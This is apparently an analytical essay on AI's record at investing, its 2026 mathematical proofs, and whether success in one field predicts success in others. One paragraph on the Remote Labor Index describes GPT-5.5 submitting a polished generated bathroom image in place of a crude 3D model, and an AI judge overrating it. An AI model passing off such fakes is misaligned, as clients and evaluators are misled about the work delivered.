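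In July 2026, JPMorgan strategists led by Thomas Salopek published a backtest of eight AI agents that moved money between shares and bonds as market conditions changed. All eight beat both the bank's older rules-based model and a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026). *AI基金经理更厉害？* (李佳, 2026) reported that the best agent beat the 60/40 portfolio by 0.7 percentage points a year over 20 simulated years, with less volatility.

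This is weak evidence that AI can beat an index fund. A 60/40 portfolio usually earns less than shares alone over a long period, so an agent could beat it by 0.7 points and still trail the S&P 500 by a wide margin. The 20 years also include the crashes of 2008 and 2020. An AI model trained on accounts of both may recognise the warning signs because its training data includes what followed. All eight agents won, which makes luck less likely, but shared memory would explain this as well as shared skill would. The strategists said that the result does not prove AI can consistently beat markets, and that they were wary of handing such decisions to an agent.

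The AI analyst that Ed deHaan and colleagues built at Stanford is harder to dismiss. They trained it on public market data from 1980 to 1990 to link 170 variables with later share returns. It then adjusted the portfolios of real fund managers from 1990 to 2020. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the managers had beaten their benchmarks by $2.8 million a quarter. The AI's changes would have added another $17.1 million a quarter, and it beat 93% of the managers.

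This system learned from numbers rather than modern text, so it had no knowledge of later crashes. The researchers did know about them, and they chose the data and method decades later, when people had learned a great deal about which patterns predict returns. They also had computers that no fund manager had in 1990. The simulation also can't show how prices would have reacted if every manager had used the same system.

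When deHaan presented the results, a colleague asked why he didn't start a hedge fund. One possible answer, from Grossman and Stiglitz, is that a method built from public data loses value as others adopt it. The simulation is good evidence that managers missed profitable information in the past, but much weaker evidence that anyone could earn those profits now.

### Tests that hide the companies' names

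In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the models' memory from affecting the test. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, had ten language models trade shares in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. Each model started with one million yuan in simulated money.

The test replaced every company's name with a label such as "asset_0006" and every date with a day number. The models could use tools to look up prices and compare shares, and the software translated the labels in both directions so that real names never reached the models. To check whether the labels hid the real identities, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the company and date. The best attempt got both right in 1.5% of cases, even with five guesses at the company and a margin of seven trading days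 on the date.

Hiding company names changed how StepFun's model traded. With names visible, it described one company as a defensive blue chip with strong protection against falls, although its only other information was prices and figures calculated from them. When the researchers hid the names and supplied the same numbers, it made no trades in any of the 25 trials.

Five of the ten models beat the index, and the best earned more than twice the index's return. The researchers split each portfolio's return into three parts: the return on shares in general, the return from the portfolio's style (for example, a preference for shares that had recently risen), and the remainder, attributed to the choice of particular shares. The last column below shows this remainder.

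| Portfolio | Total return | Largest fall from a peak | Contribution of share picking, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 24.5% | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 24.6% | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 26.7% | +0.2 |
| CSI 300 index | 36.9% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 49.7% | −38.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | 45.5% | −77.8 |

In *AI cannot pick stocks*, the investment strategist Joachim Klement (2026) treats the last column as the real result. He points out that only Claude's share picking added anything, and only a tiny amount. He says the test lasted 16 months, but it lasted about 27.

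Klement is right that the returns don't demonstrate skill. Even Qwen's information ratio was only 0.48, which over two and a quarter years gives a *t*-statistic of about 0.7. Five winners out of ten is also what coin tosses would produce on average. An older kind of program, which the researchers trained only to predict share returns, would have been a better choice for trading these shares. It made 86.6%, and its largest fall was 7.4%.

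But his title overstates the result. The models had no news, company accounts or names, and a human analyst would also struggle to pick shares from anonymous price charts. Hiding the names stopped the models from recalling past share prices, but also from using legitimate knowledge of the businesses. The test shows that these models had no clear advantage in reading prices, which is a small part of what a good investor does.

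Wang's benchmark covers some of that gap because its agents could read news. Six models invested in large US companies in 91 simulated runs, with $100,000 in each run. The runs were set in the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. The models could see each headline only after it was published, and Wang tested each period both with and without names. None of the 91 runs earned a significant excess return after Wang accounted for the market and investment style.

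Across all the runs, the average excess return was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these agents as a group almost certainly had no useful advantage. Any single run is weak evidence, because its yearly excess return had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, and two runs of the same model ended 5.2 points apart on average.

Their decisions explain why. When Wang replaced each share the agents traded with a random one from the same sector on the same day, the results were about as good. The agents preferred companies with good news, but good news didn't predict the next week's returns, and two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the news. The agents also handled the 2020 crash badly, with 69% of their money in shares at the peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

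These were small and medium-sized models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, in a simple scaffold that let them trade once a week. The strongest systems of late 2026 might do better, but neither test included them.

### Live contests

*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) notes that models can't have memorized the results of live trading, because nobody has written about them yet. The company Nof1 ran the best-known live contest, Alpha Arena, in the autumn of 2025. It gave six models the same prompts and $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

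Four of the six AI models in a cryptocurrency trading tournament lost money. Qwen3 Max won with $12,231 and GPT-5 came last with $4,126, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Together the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300, a loss of 30%. This is weak evidence about whether AI can beat an index fund, because cryptocurrency prices swing much more than share prices.

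The next season was a closer test of beating an index fund. Eight models traded US shares with $10,000 each from 20 November to 3 December 2025, according to *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student research project. But two weeks is far too short to measure skill. An investor with an information ratio of 0.5 would have an expected *t*-statistic of about 0.1 over that period, so the final ranking would be almost entirely due to chance.

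Longer contests are rare. ThinkAdvisor (2026) suggests that trading arenas may be short because they mostly lose money, and says that many organisers use them to launch other products. This creates another selection effect, since an organiser has little reason to continue a contest that makes its product look bad.

### AI at real funds

Modern language models are only a few years old, so no fund run by one can have a long record. The best-known fund associated with them, Situational Awareness, is run by a person, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He started it with about $225 million and bet heavily on companies that supply the AI industry. Duprey (2026), in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude*, reports that the fund pays about $18 million a year for Anthropic's model to help with research.

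The fund gained more than 1,000% in total and grew to over $20 billion in about two years, then lost 65% in one quarter. It had borrowed so heavily that its investments were at times worth four times its own money, so a 25% fall in their value would have wiped out all of that money. When technology shares dropped, its lenders forced it to sell most of its portfolio.

An investor who put in $100 at the start would have had $1,100 at the peak and $385 after the loss, while one who put in $100 at the peak would have had $35. Most of the fund's money can't have been there at the start, so the percentage gain is a poor guide to how its investors did as a group. The result is also weak evidence about Claude's ability, because the public record doesn't show which decisions Claude influenced.

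Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that mathematics limits how fast a portfolio can compound. In the standard formula, an investor who borrows to multiply a strategy by L can expect long-run growth of about

L × m − L² × s² / 2

above the return on cash, where *m* is the strategy's yearly return above cash and *s* is its volatility. More borrowing helps at first, but the second term grows faster and eventually wins. The highest possible growth rate is half the square of the Sharpe ratio. With a good ratio of 0.5, that is about 13% a year. To expect 439% a year, an investor would need a ratio of at least 1.8 and would have to borrow exactly the right amount. A return that high in one year is therefore more likely to mean that a fund took too much risk and got lucky.

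Funds in China that trade by computer model beat human managers by more than 20 percentage points in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Quantum Funds Surge in Popularity as AI Outperforms Human Traders* (2026), which credits their use of AI. But that result covers only one year, and it doesn't show that the funds beat an index, because the human managers may have trailed it. The industry launched more than 6,000 such products that year, so some will have excellent records by luck. ChinaTechNews also expects excess returns to become harder to earn as more of these funds compete.

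Private investors have started building their own systems. Joel Rieger, a former software sales executive in Los Angeles, used Claude to build a program that trades options on the S&P 500. It lost 25% last year and had gained about 14% by August 2026, according to *散户的外挂来了？* (凤凰AI研究院, 2026). With no money added or withdrawn, that would be a combined loss of about 14.5%, though Rieger says he has made back what he lost. He checks the program every day because AI often makes confident mistakes. It trades with about 5% of his portfolio, and he plans to keep most of his savings in index funds.

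In the same article, the finance researcher Irene Aldridge warns that people who rely on similar models from a few companies will get similar answers and make markets more volatile. Such crowding would also make an AI investor's past record less useful. When others copy a strategy, their buying raises the price of its holdings and improves its returns. The strategy can then lose much more when they all sell.

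### FutureSearch's 25 per cent

In 2026, the founder of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, told the writer of Astral Codex Ten that the company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio. Such a portfolio bets on some shares to rise and others to fall, in roughly equal amounts, so that market-wide moves mostly cancel out.

The blogger believed the claim but noted that the results could be luck. The founder reported similar margins on two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, which makes luck less likely. Good forecasting should also help with investing, and in finance AI systems were already about as good as the best human forecasters. An AI can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need hours for each.

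But the blog gives no starting date, sum of money, level of risk or audited accounts. It also isn't clear what "beating the stock market" means for a portfolio designed not to follow the market. The blogger heard the claim around a conference for prediction markets, where founders with good results have more reason to talk about their results than founders whose systems lost money.

A real advantage of that size would be easy to prove. If the portfolio beat its benchmark by 25 points a year with a standard deviation of 10 points, its information ratio would be 2.5, and one year of returns would be enough to pass the usual test for statistical significance. FutureSearch might reasonably keep its trades secret to stop others copying them, but an auditor could confirm the returns without publishing them.

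### What would count as consistent

Sharpe recommends choosing the benchmark in advance and using an alternative that the investor could have bought. For the popular version of the feat, the benchmark would be an S&P 500 index fund with dividends included, and both returns would be measured after costs. The AI would trade real money through a real broker, and its owner would declare every account in advance, including any that later closed.

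The 15 to 20 years suggested earlier would suit an AI with an ordinary advantage. An AI with a very high information ratio could show much sooner that its results were unlikely to be due to chance, especially if it made thousands of small, unrelated bets, but it should still have to trade through at least one serious crash. Wang's agents did well relative to the index in 2022 simply because they held a lot of cash, and the same habit cost them money in 2026.

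The *t* needed to show skill also rises with the number of systems competing. If 100 unskilled systems compete, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will reach a *t* of 2. To keep the risk of mistaking luck for skill as low as it is for a single system, the best of 100 would need a *t* of about 3.5, which would take 49 years to reach with an information ratio of 0.5.

Finally, the record has to show risk as well as return: how much the system borrowed, its largest drop in value, and how much of its return a cheap fund with the same investment style would have earned. None of the AI records so far comes close to meeting these conditions.

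| Record | Period | Real money | Compared with | Risk | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's agents | 20 simulated years | None | 60% shares, 40% bonds | Best agent less volatile than the benchmark | 8 |
| Stanford's AI analyst | 1990–2020, simulated | None | Human managers' portfolios | Returns adjusted for a benchmark | 1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 27 months, simulated | None | CSI 300 | Largest falls of 16–50% | 10 |
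| Wang's benchmark | Three periods of up to a year, simulated | None | S&P 500 fund | 2–98% of money in shares | 6 models, 91 runs |
| Alpha Arena, first season | Just over two weeks | $10,000 each | Starting balance | Losses of up to 59% | 6 |
| Situational Awareness (run by a person) | About two years | Over $20 billion at its peak | No index named | Borrowing up to four times its own money, 65% loss in a quarter | 1 |
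| FutureSearch | Not given | Not given | "The stock market" | Market-neutral, volatility not given | 1 |

Unlike a human investor, an AI model is unlikely to trade for 15 years, because companies replace their models every few months. If the owner keeps switching to the newest model, the record covers several different systems. The sensible solution is to test a fixed procedure, such as always using a particular company's latest general model with the same scaffold, and to treat the system as a new entrant if anything else changes. Investors already judge funds in much the same way when the managers change.

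AI has not yet consistently beaten an index fund, and whether it can is still an open question. If a system with an information ratio of 1 started trading in January 2027, its expected *t*-statistic would reach 2 at the end of 2030. With a ratio of 0.5, it would take until the end of 2042.

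## Whether success at one top feat predicts success at the others

By December 2026 AI had proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics, but its results in novels, games and investing were much more modest. Anyone forecasting all of these feats has to decide how much the success in mathematics should change the forecast for the others.

One view is that a single general ability drives success at all the feats, so AI should achieve the others within a few generations of models after mathematics. The other is that each feat needs its own skills and AI acquires them fastest where a computer can check the results, in which case success in mathematics could come years before success in fiction. Which view is right also affects the probability that AI will achieve all the feats, because feats that share a cause tend to succeed or fail together.

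### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote its results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is wrong by no more than about 1.1 million. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, steered the search from a simpler setting to one where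 two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

He published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says that is probably more than people had ever written in the language. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

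Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson describes in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent and the determinant, two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. Both use all the products that can be made by multiplying one entry from each row and column. The permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts half of them. The subtractions allow a shortcut for computing the determinant of a large table quickly. The new proofs show that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, at least with ordinary addition and multiplication.

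These are the successes that made the news. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is better evidence of how often AI succeeds, because the number of attempts is known. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), an unreleased model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It produced solutions or progress on 372, or about one in eleven. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error.

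A success rate of one in eleven would be poor on homework but is extraordinary on research problems. Trying thousands of problems also doesn't weaken the evidence in the way that publishing thousands of novels does, because a novel can sell by luck, but a false proof is still false even if the model made 4,000 attempts.

### Why mathematics came first

The usual explanation is that a computer can check a proof quickly and cheaply. A developer has a model write many attempts at a problem and runs each through a checker. Training then makes the model more likely to use the kinds of steps that led to a correct proof, and the model tries again. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how the proof checker Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to recheck proofs by hand. Automatic checking also lets developers grade attempts that nobody has read. If each check took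 a minute, 1,000 computers could grade 1.44 million attempts a day.

Novels are much slower to grade. At 250 words a minute, a reader needs six hours for a 90,000-word book, so reading a million novels once each would keep about 3,000 people busy full time for a year. Their grades would also conflict, since readers disagree about even short passages. Sales take months to come in and depend on the cover, publicity and luck.

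In investing, a program can grade a trade automatically, but the grade is mostly noise. A skilled investor with an information ratio of 0.5 would still trail the index in about 31% of years, while an unskilled one would beat it in half of them. Developers also can't produce more market history, and the models may have already memorized what exists.

| Work | Who or what grades it | Time to a result | Reliability |
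|---|---|---|---|
| A proof | A program | Minutes or hours | Very high |
| A game's code | A program and test runs | Minutes or hours | High for known requirements |
| Whether a game is fun | Players | Hours or weeks | Players differ |
| A novel | Readers and buyers | Hours for one reader, months for sales | Readers differ, and luck affects sales |
| An investment strategy | Market prices | Years | Low over short periods |

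Even in mathematics, the checker can't fully replace experts. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), Yates points out that experts still have to confirm that the theorem in the Lean code is the one people meant. This takes much less work than checking 17 million lines of code.

The explanation based on checking applies mainly to work that surpasses the examples a model learned from. A model can learn to write like published novelists by imitating them, without a checker, which is probably why fine-tuned models could beat trained writers at 450-word passages. To write better than every book it was trained on, a model needs a way to tell which of its attempts are better, and nobody has a quick and reliable way to do that for whole novels.

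AI's success at persuasion also fits this account. No program can prove that an argument is persuasive, but researchers can measure within minutes whether a conversation has changed someone's mind, so feedback comes much faster than it does for fiction.

AI's greater success in mathematics may partly reflect effort. AI companies have worked hard to solve famous math problems, while none appears to have tried as hard to produce a great novel. But that difference in effort is partly due to how easily success can be verified, because a company is more likely to spend money on a problem when it can show beyond dispute that it has solved it.

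### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to this campaign in a declaration that Tao published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, according to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

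The medallists argue that a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because nobody could solve it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas, connecting them to older work and teaching them to students. A machine that quickly produces many true-or-false answers can skip all of this. They fear that the field will get more answers without the process that made answers useful.

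Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, was written by many people and runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He thinks people can study and interpret an AI's proof afterwards, as they do with difficult human proofs.

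The Riemann proof came two months later and was a much harder case for both sides. Alpöge's attempt at a version for people to read passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but not why, though they may eventually extract a short explanation, as Nguyen would expect.

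The declaration's point about proxies matters most for forecasting. A person who proves a great theorem can nearly always explain it, choose a good next problem and recognise an elegant argument, because people learn these skills together. A machine can have one of these skills without the others. Writing a book is also much more like explaining an idea clearly than like proving a theorem. The Riemann result is therefore strong evidence about AI's ability to reason, but weak evidence about its ability to hold a reader's attention for 300 pages.

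### The common factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A single factor explained about 80% of the variation in scores, and three factors together explained about 97%.

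To find such a factor, researchers look for the one weighted average of the test scores that best reproduces all the differences between models. If every pair of *p* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share of the variation that one factor explains is

(1 + (*p* − 1)*r*) / *p*

With eight tests, a share of 80% means a high correlation, about 0.77, between any two of them. People's scores on different mental tests are also correlated, but usually less strongly.

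There are good reasons not to treat this number as a measure of general intelligence. The models differed greatly in size and amount of training text, and increasing either improves scores on almost every task. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children aged five to 15 because both increase with age. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023) and preferred three separate factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

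The tests in these studies also had answer keys, so their common factor covers the kind of work that a computer can check. The forecaster wants to find out whether that factor extends to novels, so assuming that it does would be circular.

Even a strong common factor predicts good performance in a second field better than it predicts top performance. Suppose two abilities follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5. People in the top 0.1% for one would average about the 95th percentile for the other. With a correlation of 0.77, they would average about the 99.5th percentile, still far below the best person in a large country.

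Newer evidence covers a wider range of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. They found that AI improved mainly steadily on most tasks at once, rather than in sudden jumps on a few at a time. This is better evidence for a shared cause than exam scores are, because workers judged the results. But the tasks were ones that a language model could plausibly do, and handling them competently is much easier than writing a bestseller.

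Claude Fable 5.2 is an example of skill carrying over to a distant field. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the model's results on RoboDojo, a simulated test in which an AI controls a two-armed robot from camera images. The model beat most of the systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic says its improvement extends to robot tasks it has never explicitly trained on. This counts against Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction that specialised systems will outperform general ones.

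The same model's scores also show the limits of a single factor. By Franzen's count in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), one of Anthropic's two new models led on 13 of the 15 score lines in the company's comparison. One exception was a head-to-head test of office work, where Claude Opus 5.5, an older and cheaper model, rated 1,800 to Fable's 1,785. The usual formula for such ratings gives Opus an expected win rate of only 52%. But Fable met the written requirements of those tasks more often. Mowshowitz notes that Opus kept its lead on tests where a judge compares the finished work, and he still prefers Opus for editing.

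Other tests show larger gaps between fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including finance, law, chip design and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. If a single ability determined performance in every field, the overall leader would not be weak at programming.

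### Cotra's ten forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 offer a different check because she made them in January, before anyone knew which fields would advance fastest. She chose five fields and, for each, an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. Her results on Planned Obsolescence are as of 13 August.

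| Field | Easier task | Result | Harder task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done "in spirit" |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
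| Designing games | A decent visual novel | Probably done | A text adventure or visual novel as good as the best | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story | Close | A short film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |

By Cotra's odds, about five of her ten forecasts should come true by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). Three or four had done so with more than four months left. She judged that AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a bit ahead in both kinds of game task, and roughly on track in logistics and video. She estimated that overall progress was 30–50% faster than she had expected.

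The pattern gives a little support to both explanations. Every field was at least roughly on schedule, which fits a shared cause, but mathematics moved furthest, which fits the explanation based on checking. The scorecard measures progress against one person's expectations, though, so mathematics could also be ahead because she had underestimated it. The Riemann and VP ≠ VNP proofs have widened the lead of mathematics since August.

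Cotra adds that she chose many of the tasks because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Planning a wedding is an exception. Choosing a caterer or arranging a seating chart isn't hard, but the planner has to deal with many people over months, notice when something has gone wrong and decide what the couple would want. Cotra expects AI agents' weaknesses in reliability and judgement to matter a lot in this task. Publishing a book or running a game studio involves the same sort of work.

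Cotra's doubt about the mathematics paper also points to a gap between proving results, which a computer can check, and explaining them to readers. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with machine-checked proofs or counterexamples, reaching research level in that part of the work. But several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the papers, and she agreed that their writing was still poor.

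### Progress on paid freelance work

The strongest evidence that AI can improve quickly without an automatic checker comes from the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real projects by freelancers on Upwork. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development among the work. A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633.

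In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an AI agent receives a client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Three trained evaluators compare the result with what a professional delivered for the same brief. The AI's work passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

| System | Projects passed |
|---|---|
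| Best agent at the launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The launch score comes from the paper *Remote Labor Index*, and the last two rows come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On 240 projects, passes rose from six to about 99 in 13 months.

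Better models account for only part of the rise. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. By mid-2026 the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and agents could use more than 30 professional programs on a full desktop computer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the scaffold also included a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The critic helped, which suggests that a model's own judgement can partly replace an outside checker.

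Progress has been uneven across types of project. Early successes were mostly in audio work (sound effects, separating vocals), images (logos, advertisements), report writing and data retrieval. In mid-2026, Fable 5's ring design, animated advertisement and floor plan were visibly better than earlier attempts, but a client would not have accepted any of them. Projects that take people longer were not harder for AI. Models could finish some digital art or coding projects in minutes, yet struggled with jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. The weakness at playtesting is a direct obstacle to designing a hit game.

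At the launch, 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, for instance because a house changed shape between two drawings. Some failed in more than one way. Software can detect a missing or corrupt file, so developers should find those failures easiest to remove. A person has to recognise poor quality, which was the most common fault.

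The Center for AI Safety tried to automate that judgement. Its AI judge opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. After the researchers adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly but greatly exaggerated the improvement. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A developer who trained a model to score well with such a judge would risk rewarding fakes like this.

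A score of 41.3% still supports the idea of a general ability, since no single skill covers jewellery, animation and data analysis. But the index measures professional work, not the best work in the world, and it leaves out projects that need contact with the client or long-term evaluation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the tasks are well defined and self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do the whole job. A novelist or fund manager also has to decide what the project should be.

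Epoch AI, the research group that published Brand and Burnham's review, has tested AI on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements. The successors to these models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Leading the index therefore does not yet guarantee reliable professional work, let alone a top achievement.

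Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reaches a similar view from using the model. He considers it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but well behind them in some important areas. He also finds the gaps harder to describe than before, because they are no longer simple errors.

### Predictions for novels, games and investing by the end of 2028

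The two accounts lead to different expectations for the next two years.

| | If one general ability drives progress | If checkable results drive progress |
|---|---|---|
| Novels | Readers in blind tests like whole AI novels as much as those of established authors, and the style improves along with the plot | Contradictions in the plot disappear, but trained readers still prefer good human novels |
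| Games | Games become more fun as quickly as they become larger and more reliable | Games become larger and have fewer bugs, but a person still has to make them fun |
| Investing | AI becomes better than professionals at research and forecasting, though competition limits its returns | AI becomes better at analysing accounts and writing trading software, with little gain in choosing shares |

Most of the evidence suggests that AI's success depends on both general ability and the quality of feedback in each field. General ability seems to bring AI up to professional level in many kinds of work, including work that only people can judge. But AI has clearly matched or passed the best humans mainly where feedback is fast and reliable. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis should therefore raise expectations most for the programming side of games, less for novels, and least for investment returns,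 where rivals can use the same models.

A blind test of complete novels could distinguish between the two accounts, but a test of short passages couldn't, because AI already does well at those. A bestseller would be weaker evidence than a blind test, since a skilled person could supply the judgement that the AI lacked.

Investment results will provide little evidence by 2028 on either account, because an AI system would need an information ratio of about 1.4 to expect a statistically convincing record in two years. A good AI investor will be nearly as likely as a bad one to lack such a record by then.

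Games offer the quickest test, because researchers can score the same game for both its features and how much people enjoy it. On *GameXpert-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor almost entirely in features. If enjoyment scores start to catch up in the next generations of models, the case for a general ability will be much stronger. If features become nearly perfect but players enjoy the games no more than they do now, success in mathematics will have been a poor predictor of success in games.

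## How to state and score a claim that joins many hard tasks

People who agree on AI's chances at each feat can still disagree on its chance of achieving them all, partly because they combine the probabilities differently and partly because they word the claim differently.

### The arithmetic of a joint claim

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten tasks an 80% chance of success by a certain date. If the tasks are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds for the others, the chance that all ten succeed is

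0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. Someone can therefore be optimistic about every task and still expect the joint claim to fail.

If the tasks aren't independent, the chance that all ten succeed can be anywhere from zero to 80%. It's 80% if the tasks always succeed or fail together. It's zero if exactly eight of the ten succeed every time, with the eight varying so that each task still has an 80% chance.

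A rule that requires only eight successes out of ten is much easier to meet. For independent tasks, its probability is the sum of the chances of exactly eight, nine and ten successes:

(45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2²) + (10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2) + 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.68

where 45 is the number of ways to choose the two tasks that fail.

The outcomes of real tasks are probably correlated, but not perfectly, because they share some causes. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI progresses quickly, in which case each task has a 95% chance of success, and a 25% chance that it progresses slowly, in which case each task has a 35% chance. Each task's overall chance of success is still 80%.

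| How the ten tasks are related | All ten succeed | At least eight succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 68% |
| Shared dependence on the pace of progress | 45% | 74% |
| All succeed or all fail | 80% | 80% |
| Exactly eight always succeed | 0% | 100% |

The shared cause quadruples the chance that all ten tasks succeed but adds only six percentage points to the chance that at least eight do, because each task was already likely to succeed. If each had a 50% chance, the probability of at least eight successes would be about 5% for independent tasks and 50% for tasks that succeed or fail together.

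Correlation between tasks matters much less when one task is far harder than the rest. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of writing a bestseller, the same chance of making a hit game, and a 10% chance of consistently beating an index fund. The chance of all three is 8% if they are independent and at most 10% however strongly they are correlated, because a joint claim is never more likely than its least likely part. People who disagree about the joint claim should therefore spend most of their time discussing whether AI can beat an index fund.

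### Two opposite errors

People often overrate a joint claim because a detailed story is easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario required two events instead of one.

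A vivid forecast about AI can have the same effect. "By 2030 a single model will write bestsellers, design hit games and outperform Wall Street" may seem more believable than "by 2030 an AI will outperform Wall Street", because the longer forecast describes a coherent world. But it can't come true unless the shorter one does.

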